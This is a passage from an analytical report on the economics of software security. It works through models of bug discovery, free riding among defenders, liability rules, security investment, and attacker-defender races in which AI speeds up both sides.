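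Adding new code can keep a program from ever reaching its long-run behavior. Brady and colleagues treat a program's failure rate as the sum of the rates of its parts. Suppose an old part with K = 1 has had a million hours of testing, and a new feature with K = 0.1 has had 1,000. The new feature is much smaller, but it contributes 100 times as much to the failure rate. A vendor that adds features fast enough can cancel all the gains from fixing bugs. Anderson thought commercial vendors were more prone to this than volunteers, who mostly write features they need themselves.

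Source code also makes it easier for an attacker to tell which parts are new. Anderson argues that this is part of λ, so in theory it changes nothing. But a vendor's own testers know which code is new whether or not it is published, so publication gives this advantage mainly to outsiders, including attackers.

### Related bugs and hostile testers

If bugs resemble one another, finding one makes the others easier to find, and the side that reacts first gains. Attackers reacted first to stack overflows, and could write one program to bombard any target with unsuitable inputs. Defenders later caught up with compiler checks, automatic code analysis and training for programmers. The K/t law has no term for this kind of learning. Whether this learning favors open or closed systems depends on whether publication speeds up the search for related bugs more than it speeds up their removal.

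A speaker who followed Anderson at an event objected to treating attacks as random failures (Help Net Security, *Security and open source*). If a library calculates the square root of 2 wrongly, people will switch to another library or avoid taking that root, but some people will make it their priority to trigger a security flaw on other people's computers. The speaker concluded that this must affect any statistical analysis.

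It affects some parts of Anderson's argument more than others. If an hour of an attacker's time is worth ten hours of an ordinary tester's, he finds the next flaw ten times sooner in open and closed systems alike, so the equivalence still holds. The claim that outsiders soon outweigh the vendor's own testers is more doubtful. People trying out a new word processor rarely feed it malicious files, so thousands of them may add very little security testing. If insiders with the source do most of the useful testing, a closed product resembles the 50,000-hour case in the table more than the 10,000-hour one.

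Anderson recognized that motivation affects how well people find flaws. He wrote that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at it than the rivals and students who attack a product after its release. In the early 1990s, Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the system. Such a change can bring in a new group of skilled attackers almost overnight, with no matching increase on the defenders' side.

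### Differences in code quality

The constant K may also differ between open and closed programs. Programmers may take more care when they know others will read their work, and Anderson noted that many contributors to open projects were graduate students, who tend to be capable. Commercial deadlines can make good programmers careless. If an open program has half the K of a closed one, the attacker needs twice as long at every stage.

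Anderson compared Windows with Linux to look for such an advantage. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. He reasoned that the extra testing should have made Windows 10 to 20 times more reliable, that it clearly hadn't, and that better code or more effective testing must make up the difference for Linux.

His own model leads to a different conclusion. Suppose both programs have the same K and have been in use equally long, but Windows has 15 times as many users. Windows then gets 15 times as many hours of testing each year, but each hour is one fifteenth as likely to reveal a flaw, so the model predicts the same number of reports for both. Equal counts of fifty a year are therefore consistent with equally good code, and they are not evidence that K was lower for Linux.

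### Why equal help does not mean an even contest

The theorem compares an open system with a closed one, but it does not establish how attackers compare with defenders. Under K/t, an attacker needs t/K hours to find a flaw after the defenders have tested for t hours. If K is 50 and the defenders have tested for a million hours, the attacker needs 20,000. If they test for another million, he needs 40,000, which is still one fiftieth of their total. He would need more time than the defenders spent only if K were below 1.

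Publishing or hiding the code does not change this ratio as long as both sides have the same access. The Register's *Open and closed security are roughly equivalent* reports that Anderson made the same point to a Linux user group in London, telling them that attackers have a constant-factor advantage even when they can't see the source. A constant-factor advantage is a milder asymmetry than the one in the million-bug program, where each additional hour of defense adds almost nothing to the attacker's work.

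Anderson compares the equivalence of open and closed systems to a result about auctions. In a sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid; in an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left; and in an all-pay auction, the losers pay as well. Under ideal conditions, the seller earns the same on average from all three, because bidders adapt to the rules. This doesn't mean the seller gets a good price, and the equivalence of open and closed systems likewise doesn't mean that either is secure.

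In practice, a phone company that fears for its survival is risk-averse, and may pay more in a sealed-bid auction. If the bidders' private information is correlated, an English auction should raise more. European governments sold radio spectrum to phone companies under slightly different auction rules, and Britain and Denmark raised huge sums while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little.

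Economists could compare those sales because several countries had sold much the same thing under different rules. Anderson had no such comparison for software, so he suggested looking for a program whose code had split into open and closed versions and measuring how fast each became more reliable.

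## How the efforts of many defenders add up

The reliability growth models measure testing in total hours, as if the defenders were one team with a fixed budget. In practice, each defender decides how much work to do, and most would happily leave it to someone else. Security can also depend more on one person's work than on the total. One administrator who never installs patches can undo the work of all the others, and one good programmer can sometimes make up for many idle ones.

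Economists had already studied this problem for public goods, which everyone can use regardless of who paid for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual contributions can determine what everybody gets. The amount everybody gets is the sum of the contributions under total effort, the smallest contribution under weakest link, and the largest under best shot. His example of weakest link was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each family builds its own stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. A city under missile attack is an example of best shot if its survival depends on the single best defensive shot.

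The economist Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three cases to computer systems. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, give a software example of each. Testing for vulnerabilities may depend on total effort, since every tester's finds add to the result. A program's correctness can depend on the weakest link, because the most careless programmer may introduce a flaw. Security may also depend on the best shot, the work of one person such as the architect who designs the system's defenses.

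### Two defenders and one system

In Varian's model, defender i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and receives a value of vᵢ if the system works. The function F combines the two defenders' efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. Each defender's expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ,

where F is x₁ + x₂ under total effort, min(x₁, x₂) under weakest link and max(x₁, x₂) under best shot.

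Suppose that P = 1 − e^(−F), the same curve that gave the chance of finding a single bug. Ann and Bob each value a working system at 10, but a unit of effort costs Ann 1 and Bob 2. One more unit of F is worth about 10e^(−F) to each of them. Working alone, Ann would stop when this value fell to 1, at F = 2.3 and a reliability of 90%, and Bob would stop when it fell to 2, at F = 1.6 and a reliability of 80%.

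Under total effort, Ann therefore does all the work. Once she has brought the system to 90%, more effort would cost Bob twice what he would gain. This is the only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither person can do better by changing only their own effort. Bob free-rides, benefiting from Ann's work without contributing, and ends up with 9 while she gets 6.7. The best result for the two together is 95%, since an extra unit of effort is worth 20e^(−F) to the pair. Ann stops at 90% because half of that benefit would go to Bob.

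Under weakest link, neither gains by working harder than the other. Bob won't go beyond 80%, so Ann stops there too, and nobody free-rides. The optimum is 85%, lower than under total effort because both have to do the work, at a combined cost of 3 per unit. Bob would lose slightly from the move to 85%, but Ann would gain enough to compensate him. Any level of equal effort below 80% is also an equilibrium, even zero, since Bob's work is wasted if Ann does nothing. Varian expects the 80% equilibrium because both prefer it.

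| Case | Who works if each acts alone | Reliability | Who works at the optimum | Reliability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Ann | 90% | Ann | 95% |
| Weakest link | Both equally | 80% at most | Both equally | 85% |
| Best shot | Ann, or Bob | 90%, or 80% | Ann | 95% |

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with Ann doing the work. The optimum is the same, but this example has a second equilibrium. If Bob has already brought the system to 80%, Ann can't build on his work. She would have to spend 2.3 on a better defense of her own to gain 1, so she leaves the job to Bob, even though he is worse at it.

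Under total effort, Ann can bring about the same result by committing first to do nothing. Bob then has to supply 80%, and her payoff rises from 6.7 to 8. Varian therefore advises having the person with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first. Here that is Bob, who would do nothing, and Ann would then supply 90%.

### Adding more defenders

When every defender values the system at 10, reliability under total effort is one minus a tenth of the lowest cost in the group. Under weakest link, it is at best one minus a tenth of the highest cost. If someone with a cost of 0.5 joins Ann and Bob, reliability rises to 95% under total effort, while the best possible reliability under weakest link stays at 80%. If the newcomer's cost is 4 instead, reliability under total effort stays at 90%, and the best possible under weakest link falls to 60%.

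A larger group is more likely to include both an unusually capable defender and an unusually reluctant one. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a group of n defenders has an average reliability of n/(n + 1) under total effort and 1/(n + 1) under weakest link. These averages are 80% and 20% for four defenders, and 90% and 10% for nine.

Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but more competent programmers. In Varian's model, all but one of the testers would be idle, so hiring another would help only if the new one were better than the rest. A company that pays its testers for their hours does not have this problem. The advice about programmers is harder to follow, as Anderson and Moore admit, because competence is hard to measure.

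Identical defenders are an exception because the best and the worst of them are the same. If everyone has Ann's cost of 1, reliability is 90% under both total effort and weakest link, however many defenders there are. Under total effort, this falls further short of the optimum as defenders are added, because each unit of work would benefit more people. With ten defenders, the optimum is 99%. Under weakest link, ten defenders get ten times the benefit but must also do ten times the work, so the optimum stays at 90% and self-interest is enough to reach it. Hirshleifer likewise found that weakest link reduces the usual shortfall in public goods and that best shot worsens it. He used this to explain why people are so unselfish in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

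The exception is fragile. If each of 100 identical defenders has an independent 1% chance of making no effort, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes none, which wastes the others' work. What the defenders know about one another also matters. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when players know only their own costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient, although the players are alike before they learn those costs. Some of the fragility comes from assuming that security depends only on the lowest effort. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) also covers "weaker-link" goods, a milder version of Hirshleifer's case, and finds that they have only one equilibrium.

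### Fines, liability and due care

Under total effort, a fine can raise reliability from 90% to 95%. If Ann must pay a fine of 10, equal to Bob's loss, whenever the system fails, she bears the whole loss and works until 20e^(−F) = 1. (Varian's printed formula adds the fine to her payoff instead of subtracting it, but the condition he derives is correct.) The fine should fall on whoever can prevent failures most cheaply.

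Under strict liability, Ann pays Bob the same sum when the system fails, no matter how careful she was. Bob then receives 10 whether or not the system works, so he makes no effort, which is what he should do under total effort. But if the payment exceeds his loss, he would prefer the system to fail. Varian thought this a real danger, because each failure would attract many plaintiffs seeking as much as they could get.

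Strict liability doesn't work under weakest link, where Bob's effort is essential and full compensation removes his reason to make it. Varian recommends a negligence rule instead. A court sets a level of due care, and anyone who falls short of it pays for the other's loss if the system fails. If the level is set at the optimum, Bob faces the full loss of 20 until he reaches it. Just short of 85%, another unit of effort would save him about 3 and cost him 2, so he keeps adding effort until he meets the standard. Neither he nor Ann has any reason to exceed it. The same rule works under total effort.

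The court has to know the right level of effort and be able to check whether people met it. It could look up when a company installed a patch, but judging how carefully a programmer had worked would be much harder.

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) compared policies against ransomware in a simulated economy of attackers and defenders. It concluded that better coordination among defenders would help more than better decisions by each one. According to their university's account of the work, *Virtual Security Testbed Helps Policymakers Prepare for Real-World Threats* (Young, 2025), substantial improvements came only when minimum standards applied to everyone. A weakest-link effect also appeared without being programmed in, because attackers who broke into poorly defended systems could go on to better defended ones. The simulation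 supports Varian's case for a due-care standard, but it makes similar assumptions about self-interest.

### When the attacker responds

Varian's last extension adds an attacker whose effort, y, cancels an equal amount of the defender's effort, x. The system works with probability P(x − y). The defender pays c per unit of effort and gains v if the system works, while the attacker pays d and gains w if it fails. The model does not include the number of flaws. Varian concludes that the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit determines the outcome. If c/v is lower than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him out. If c/v is higher, the defender must work at full capacity.

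The equation Varian uses to find the attacker's best level of effort gives the worst one instead. If each further unit of defense adds less reliability than the one before, each further unit of attack must remove more, so the attacker does best either to stay away or to attack with everything he has.

Suppose the defender has Ann's costs and works up to 90%. An attacker who values a break-in at 5 and pays 1 per unit of effort has a cost-to-value ratio of 0.2, against the defender's 0.1, so by Varian's rule he should give up. But he could match the defender's entire effort for 2.3 and be certain of a prize worth 5. If he paid 2 per unit, matching would cost 4.6, and he would do slightly better to stay away. In this example, an attacker with the capacity for a large attack should give up only if his ratio is at least about four times the defender's.

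*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests in finding and repairing flaws, and an attacker who then responds. Enough investment always deters the attacker, but whether deterrence is worthwhile depends on the cost of finding and repairing flaws. Responding better to break-ins can also reduce the defender's losses, even if break-ins remain just as frequent.

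*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) tested a contest of this kind on 96 students. The defender had to hold four targets to win 200 tokens, while the attacker needed only one to win 40 or 80. Both sides lost whatever they spent. In one version, a player's chance of winning a target equaled their share of the tokens placed on it. When the attacker's prize was 40, attackers spent about 18 tokens a round and defenders about 78, yet attackers won 51% of the time.

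This agrees closely with the theory, which predicts that the defender has an 83% chance of holding each target and therefore only a 48% chance of holding all four. Varian's minimum gives a higher estimate of the defender's chances. It rates a system with two 80% components at 80%, but if the components fail independently, the chance that both hold is 64%.

In another version, whoever placed more tokens on a target won it for certain. Attackers won 33% of the time with the smaller prize and 68% with the larger one. With the larger prize, defenders left all four targets undefended in 30% of rounds, so defenders may be the side that gives up. Attackers usually concentrated on a single target, as the theory predicts for this version. They also did so more than half the time in the version with shared odds, where spreading their tokens would have earned them more. A defender who plays repeatedly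 can also wait to see where attackers strike, a strategy Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore have modeled.

### Backups and weaker neighbors

Varian's defenders can only make a break-in less likely, but real ones can also keep backups, so that a break-in does less damage. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, call the first choice protection and the second self-insurance. Player i's expected payoff is

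M − pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − H) − beᵢ − csᵢ,

where M is the player's starting wealth, p the probability of an attack and L the loss. Protection eᵢ and self-insurance sᵢ run from 0 to 1, and b and c are what they cost at full strength. H combines everyone's protection, while insurance helps only the person who buys it.

Suppose the expected loss pL is 10, full protection costs 1, and full insurance through backups costs 2. Under weakest link, if everyone protects at level e, each person's losses and costs total 10(1 − e) + e, which is less than the cost of insurance only if e is above about 89%. So one neighbor below that level is enough to make everyone else abandon protection and rely on backups, even though protection costs half as much.

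Grossklags and colleagues define total effort as the average of everyone's protection, which reverses Varian's result that more defenders help. In a network of 100, a player who pays 1 for full protection lowers his expected loss by only 0.1. So all 100 players buy insurance for 2 each, although they could have stopped every attack by paying 1 each for protection.

They also report that best shot has no equilibrium with protection, because as soon as one player protects, the others stop, and if all stop, all want to start again. This is true only if all the players act alike. Otherwise, one player can protect while the rest do nothing, and she has no reason to stop, since insurance would cost her more. The difficulty is agreeing on who that player will be.

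Their new case is the weakest target, in which the attacker breaks into only the least protected machines. A spammer who needs some computers, and doesn't care whose, behaves like this. Each player wants to be slightly better protected than the worst-protected player, so no fixed set of choices is stable and the players have to randomize. With the costs above, each player fully insures 80% of the time when there are two players and 16% of the time when there are ten, because in the larger group somebody else is more likely to be the victim.

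The cheapest arrangement for the whole group is to sacrifice one well-insured machine, which could be a honeypot (a computer set up to attract attackers), and give the others minimal protection. Defenders acting alone almost always spend more than this, mainly to push the attack onto someone else. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) makes the same point about attackers who weigh a target's value against its defenses and may prefer a moderately protected bank to a poorly protected shop. Each defender's spending sends attackers elsewhere, so it is worth more to the defender than to society. But a weaker computer next door would not divert Paddy, who wants one particular list.

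### How people play these games

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had subjects contribute in turn under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

Experiments that resemble computer security have produced less orderly results. In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang observed two pairs of students and one group of three. The students used sliders to set their protection and insurance for 150 rounds of five seconds. They did not know the rules or how many others were playing, so like most computer users, they had to guess how their safety depended on other people. None of the groups settled into a predicted equilibrium, and one pair kept buying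 a lot of insurance long after their protection had begun to stop most attacks. However, seven students are too few to establish much.

In *Interdependent security experiments*, Shafran (2010) tested whether 95 students would pay for protection that depended on other people's choices. In the basic version, each member of a group of seven could pay 4 cents to reduce the risk of losing 24 cents. Paying lowered a student's risk from 40% to 38% if nobody else paid, but from 28% to 8% if everyone else did, so it was worthwhile only when enough others paid. Theory predicts that either all members of a group will pay or none will. Across all versions, this happened in only about 3% of the early rounds.

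The students seem to have reacted more to luck than to each other. Those who hadn't paid and then suffered a loss were 9 percentage points more likely to pay in the next round, but it made no difference whether paying would have been the best response to what the others had just done. Halving the price raised the share who paid by about 26 percentage points. In another version, Shafran assumed that two members had free protection, hoping the rest would then find it worthwhile to pay, but this had little effect.

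### Code review, patches and shared libraries

Code review is a total-effort problem if reviewers are interchangeable and search at random, as the reliability growth models assume. It is closer to a best-shot problem if only an expert would recognize the flaw, as may have been true of Copy Fail. If each part of a program has its own reviewer, the weakest link matters, as it did when the defenders of the ten-bug program skipped its dull tenth.

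Patch installation is often a weakest-link problem inside a company because, as *Security Games with Market Insurance* (2011) points out, a single breach of the perimeter may let an attacker use every machine inside. Between strangers on the internet, it may be a weakest-target problem, as with spam. It can also be a total-effort problem in which the people who install the patches gain almost nothing. Anderson and Moore recall that around 2000 a typical virus used infected computers to attack the website of Amazon or Microsoft. A computer's owner might well have paid $20 to save her own disk, but she was less likely to pay it to protect a rich corporation.

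Defenders can sometimes escape a weakest-link problem. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an islander on Anarchia could build a dyke around his own land. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. One of them can enclose his half with a dyke as long as three sides of the island, instead of the two he needs along the shore. If his neighbor then protects the other half, they will have built five sides instead of four, but neither depends on the other's diligence. A company does much the same when it separates parts of its network, as does Firefox with its sandbox.

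A shared library is code that many programs use for a common task, such as encryption. A repair can help every program that uses the library, so its upkeep is a public good. Upkeep is a best-shot problem if one capable maintainer can do the work, and a total-effort problem if the users contribute. In either case most users have reason to free-ride, which helps explain why some important libraries have too few maintainers. If 1,000 companies each have Ann's costs and benefits, one will bring the library to 90%, although the optimum for the whole group is 99.99%.

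A program that uses many libraries is also exposed to the weakest of them. If it uses 50 libraries whose flaws are independent, the chance that none fails is 99.5% when each is at the optimum, but only about 0.5% when each has a 90% chance of not failing.

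## Models of the race between discovery and repair

A company whose program depends on 50 libraries can't wait until all of them are free of flaws, so it has to decide how much to spend on security, which weaknesses to deal with first and how quickly to repair the ones that attackers find. In models of these decisions, the defender doesn't have to find every flaw, because a surviving flaw does harm only if an attacker uses it before the defender repairs it. A rational attacker will look for it only if the search seems likely to be profitable.

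### How much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one, and let v be the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. If it spends z, that probability falls to S(z, v). The company's expected net gain is

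(v − S(z, v))L − z,

so it should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

In the Gordon-Loeb model, each dollar spent on security achieves less than the one before, and no finite sum buys perfect security. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, L the loss if it does, and S the chance that remains after spending z. For two broad classes of the function S, the best investment is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. In one class, S = v^(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. Suppose L is $1 million and α is 1 per $100,000, so that each $100,000 works like another independent barrier. If v is 50%, the company should spend about $179,000, or 36% of the $500,000 it would otherwise expect to lose. This lowers an attacker's chance of success to 14%.

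If v is 99%, the first $100,000 lowers the attacker's chance of success only to 98% and saves about $10,000, so the company should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if v is 1%, because its expected loss is only $10,000. A company may therefore do best to protect its moderately vulnerable information and spend nothing on the most vulnerable. In the other class that Gordon and Loeb studied, however, the best investment always rises with v.

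The 37% limit does not hold in general. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* presents functions that satisfy all the original conditions but justify spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. If one condition is relaxed slightly, the figure can approach 100%. Suppose that spending $490,000 would eliminate the threat in the example, and that spending any fraction of that sum would remove the same fraction of the risk. Each dollar would then reduce the expected loss by slightly more than a dollar, so the company should spend all $490,000. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of the original classes of functions describes a real system. Even so, the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb taught, presented the 37% limit as a general guide.

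More seriously, the Gordon–Loeb model assumes that the probability of an attempted attack stays the same whatever the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who also makes strategic choices. The defender's best investment is then generally well above the Gordon–Loeb figure, and it can jump abruptly as the system's initial vulnerability changes. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and national assets, so their rule doesn't cover spending to protect something like a list of informers.

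### Waiting for the attacker to choose

The company in Gordon and Loeb's model decides on its security spending once, whereas the defender in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) decides again after each attack. The defender faces 25 possible threats and can buy a separate defense against each. In every round, the attacker picks the cheapest threat that remains open and carries it out if doing so is profitable. The attacker knows how much each threat costs to carry out, but the defender has only estimates.

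In their numerical example, the estimates start at $15,000 and rise by $1,000 from one threat to the next. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000, on an asset worth $1 million. If the estimates are exact, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest threats and the attacks stop, since the twelfth would cost the attacker $26,000. The results change as the estimates become less reliable:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses bought, if there is only one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defenses bought at first, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
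|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At level 1, the defender who can add defenses later suffers more attacks but wastes less money, earning a 53% return on security spending compared with 31% for the defender who has only one chance to buy. At levels 4 and 8, the defender with one chance knows so little about where to spend that buying nothing is the best choice. The defender who can add more later buys a few defenses and learns from attacks which others are necessary. Böhme and Moore conclude that a breach may be a side effect of a sensible policy rather than a sign of incompetence.

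Their real example is payment cards in the United Kingdom. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began supplying PIN readers for online transactions.

Waiting makes sense for a bank because one fraud costs it little and shows up in its accounts. In the numerical example, each attack takes only 2.5% of the asset's value. A defender who could not survive the first attack, or would not notice it, has no reason to wait. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed that reacting can compete with preparing in advance if the defender learns from the whole record of attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest one. Böhme and Moore add that their model counts only the defender's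 own losses. If customers or strangers bear some of the losses, the best policy for the company may be bad for everyone else.

### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

Better tools usually reach both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding vulnerabilities. Suppose a system has N vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, with neither number above N. If the two searches are independent, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is

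A × (N − D)/N.

With N = 10 and equal effort, this gives 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one vulnerability, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. At first the two sides mostly find different vulnerabilities, so more effort by both helps the attacker. Later the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker to find alone. The number of zero-days peaks when the defender has found half of the vulnerabilities, whether the attacker puts in a tenth of the defender's effort or twice as much.

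Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Fully defending any one point must stop attacks there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be likely to find a gap. Finally, the attack must achieve something if it succeeds at any point and fail if it succeeds at none. Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors interfere with each other before they can cover every path to a ship. If so, adding missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker.

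Software may also fail to meet the second condition if programmers add vulnerabilities faster than defenders find them. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds any during the contest. They also assume that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no vulnerabilities remain, whereas the rate of discovery in random testing falls much sooner. If both sides tested the million-bug program equally, the attacker's stock of zero-days would peak only after each side had tested for about 690 million hours.

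If bugs follow the K/t law, there may be no clear peak at all. An attacker who tests for a hours while the defenders test for d finds, on average,

K × ln(1 + a/d)

flaws that they miss. Doubling both a and d leaves this number unchanged. With equal effort it stays at about 0.69K until testing has gone on long enough to find the rarest bugs, and only then does it fall. The bugs in Adams's records differed so widely in rarity that the flat stretch could be very long. Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that diminishing returns don't abolish the eventual advantage to the defender, but they can postpone it almost indefinitely.

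If attackers and defenders use similar automated tools, they may find the same vulnerabilities, and each vulnerability they both find leaves the attacker one fewer zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe regard the short-term effect of automation as ambiguous because more discoveries may help the attacker, while more overlap helps the defender.

### A queue of unpatched vulnerabilities

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a vulnerability as harmless once the defender finds it, but Copy Fail remained usable for weeks after Theori reported it. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unpatched vulnerabilities as a queue. New ones join at some average rate, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker first uses it. The paper calls the number in the queue the attack surface, but this report calls it the backlog to avoid confusion with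 the term's usual meaning. In the simplest version of the model, defenders can patch at a fixed rate, while the rate of successful attacks grows in proportion to the backlog.

One example starts with five new vulnerabilities per unit of time and enough capacity to patch 2.5. Yun and colleagues represent AI as a factor of four. If both sides use it, everything happens four times as fast. If only attackers use it, vulnerabilities arrive and attackers work four times as fast, but patching capacity stays at 2.5. All the figures are per unit of time:

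| | New vulnerabilities | Patching capacity | Successful attacks, as published | Successful attacks needed to balance the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The published attack rates are too low for the stated inputs. In the long run, vulnerabilities must leave a stable queue as fast as they join it. If five arrive and defenders can patch at most 2.5, attackers must use at least the other 2.5. The last column follows this rule, and the comparison is much the same. AI on both sides multiplies successful attacks by four, and AI for attackers alone by more than six.

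The second result depends on the assumption that attackers' AI makes vulnerabilities arrive faster. If it only let attackers exploit existing vulnerabilities four times faster, the backlog would shrink to a quarter of its size, but the number of successful attacks would stay at 2.5, because each vulnerability leaves the queue after one attack. The fourfold rise with AI on both sides occurs because there are four times as many vulnerabilities, and attackers still get to half of them first, as they did before.

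Yun and colleagues chose these rates for illustration. Their measurements come from ARVO, a collection of 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects, reported between 2016 and 2024. A more general version of the queue reproduced the distribution of backlog sizes almost as well as resampling the data did. However, they divided the record into about ten regimes and fitted each one separately, which makes the close match weaker evidence for the model. ARVO gives the dates of reports and fixes but not of attacks, so they couldn't use it to test the attackers' half of the model.

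Very long repair times were much more common in the data than the simple version of the model implies. In a simulation based on the same records, a defender who kept adjusting the patching rate cut the average backlog by more than 90% without a larger total budget.

### When attackers attract more attackers

An attack doesn't remove a vulnerability, and *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models it as remaining until a defender patches it. Some attackers find the vulnerability on their own, and each active attacker attracts others, as might happen when one shares a working exploit. Each attacker uses the vulnerability once and leaves. If attackers attract newcomers faster than they leave, their number grows exponentially at a rate g, which is the rate of attraction minus the rate of departure.

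The defender discovers the vulnerability at rate δ, then patches it after any others ahead of it in the queue. If vulnerabilities arrive at rate γ and the defender can patch them at rate μ, the average time from joining the queue to being patched is 1/(μ − γ), so the effective patching rate is μ − γ. The main result is that the average number of successful attacks per vulnerability is finite only if g is smaller than both δ and μ − γ.

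After a time t, the number of attacks has grown roughly like e^(gt), while the chance that the vulnerability is still open has fallen roughly like e^(−st), where s is the slower of the two defensive rates. If g is at least as large as s, the decline never outweighs the growth, and the average number of attacks per vulnerability is infinite. Each vulnerability still suffers a finite number of attacks, but a few stay open for so long and attract so many attackers that the average has no limit.

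In the numerical example, Cosandal and colleagues double the effect of AI on both sides:

| | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Effective patching rate | Average successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| AI doubled on both sides | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No finite average |

Doubling patching capacity makes patching six times as fast, because new vulnerabilities keep arriving at the old rate. This still doesn't protect the defender, who now discovers vulnerabilities too slowly. If the budget is fixed and a unit of either rate costs the same, the best policy is to make the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate.

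The outcome depends on which rates are doubled. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers attract one another, from 0.4 to 0.8, but keep the rate at which they finish and leave at 0.25, so growth more than triples. If AI also let attackers finish twice as fast, growth would be only 0.30, and the average number of successful attacks would fall from 34 to fewer than seven. The example proves that equal improvements can change the balance between attackers and defenders, but it can't be used to predict which side real improvements will favor.

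Cosandal and colleagues assumed all the rates. They simulated at least a million vulnerabilities for each setting, which checked their algebra but not whether real attackers behave this way. The infinite average also requires an unlimited supply of attackers whose interest never fades. In a second version of the model, each attacker's ability to attract others declines over time, and the average is always finite.

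### Making the search unprofitable

The attackers in both queue models keep coming whether or not they make a profit. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan give the attacker a choice. The two sides race to find one vulnerability. The defender finds it at rate m, and an attacker who puts in effort a finds it at rate ra, where r measures how productive the effort is. The attacker therefore gets there first with probability

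ra/(ra + m).

After a break-in, the defender needs an average time of 1/μ to repair the system. The attacker earns v for each unit of time until then, and pays c_A for each unit of effort, whether or not it succeeds. The first small amount of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit, and further effort brings in less. If even the first unit isn't worth its cost, the attacker does best to stay away. This happens when

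mμ ≥ vr/c_A.

The defender can meet this condition by finding vulnerabilities faster, repairing break-ins faster, or both. As the defense approaches this threshold, the attacker gradually reduces effort, unlike the attacker in Varian's extension, whose best choice was either full effort or none.

Majumdar and Chavan's example sets v at 4 and r and c_A at 1, so the threshold is 4. If m and μ are both 1, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates raises their product from 1 to 4, which is enough to deter the attack.

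Deterring the attacker can cost more than allowing some break-ins. Suppose the defender loses 8 per unit of time during a break-in, and pays 1.5 to raise the discovery rate m by one and 2 to raise the repair rate μ by one. Doing nothing costs 4 in expected losses, and the cheapest way to deter the attacker costs about 3.4. The best policy is to raise m to 1.09 and μ to 1.63, for a total of about 3.0 in investment and expected losses. The attacker then breaks in a third of the time, and each break-in lasts about 0.6 units.

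If AI doubles r, m and μ in this example, the threshold doubles to 8 but the product of the defensive rates quadruples, so the chance of a break-in falls from 50% to 29%. If AI also halves the attacker's cost per unit of effort, the threshold rises to 16 and the chance returns to 50%, although each break-in lasts half as long. In the branching model, the same doubling made the average number of attacks infinite. The results differ because the attacker here works alone and weighs the cost, while attackers in the branching model recruit more attackers regardless of cost.

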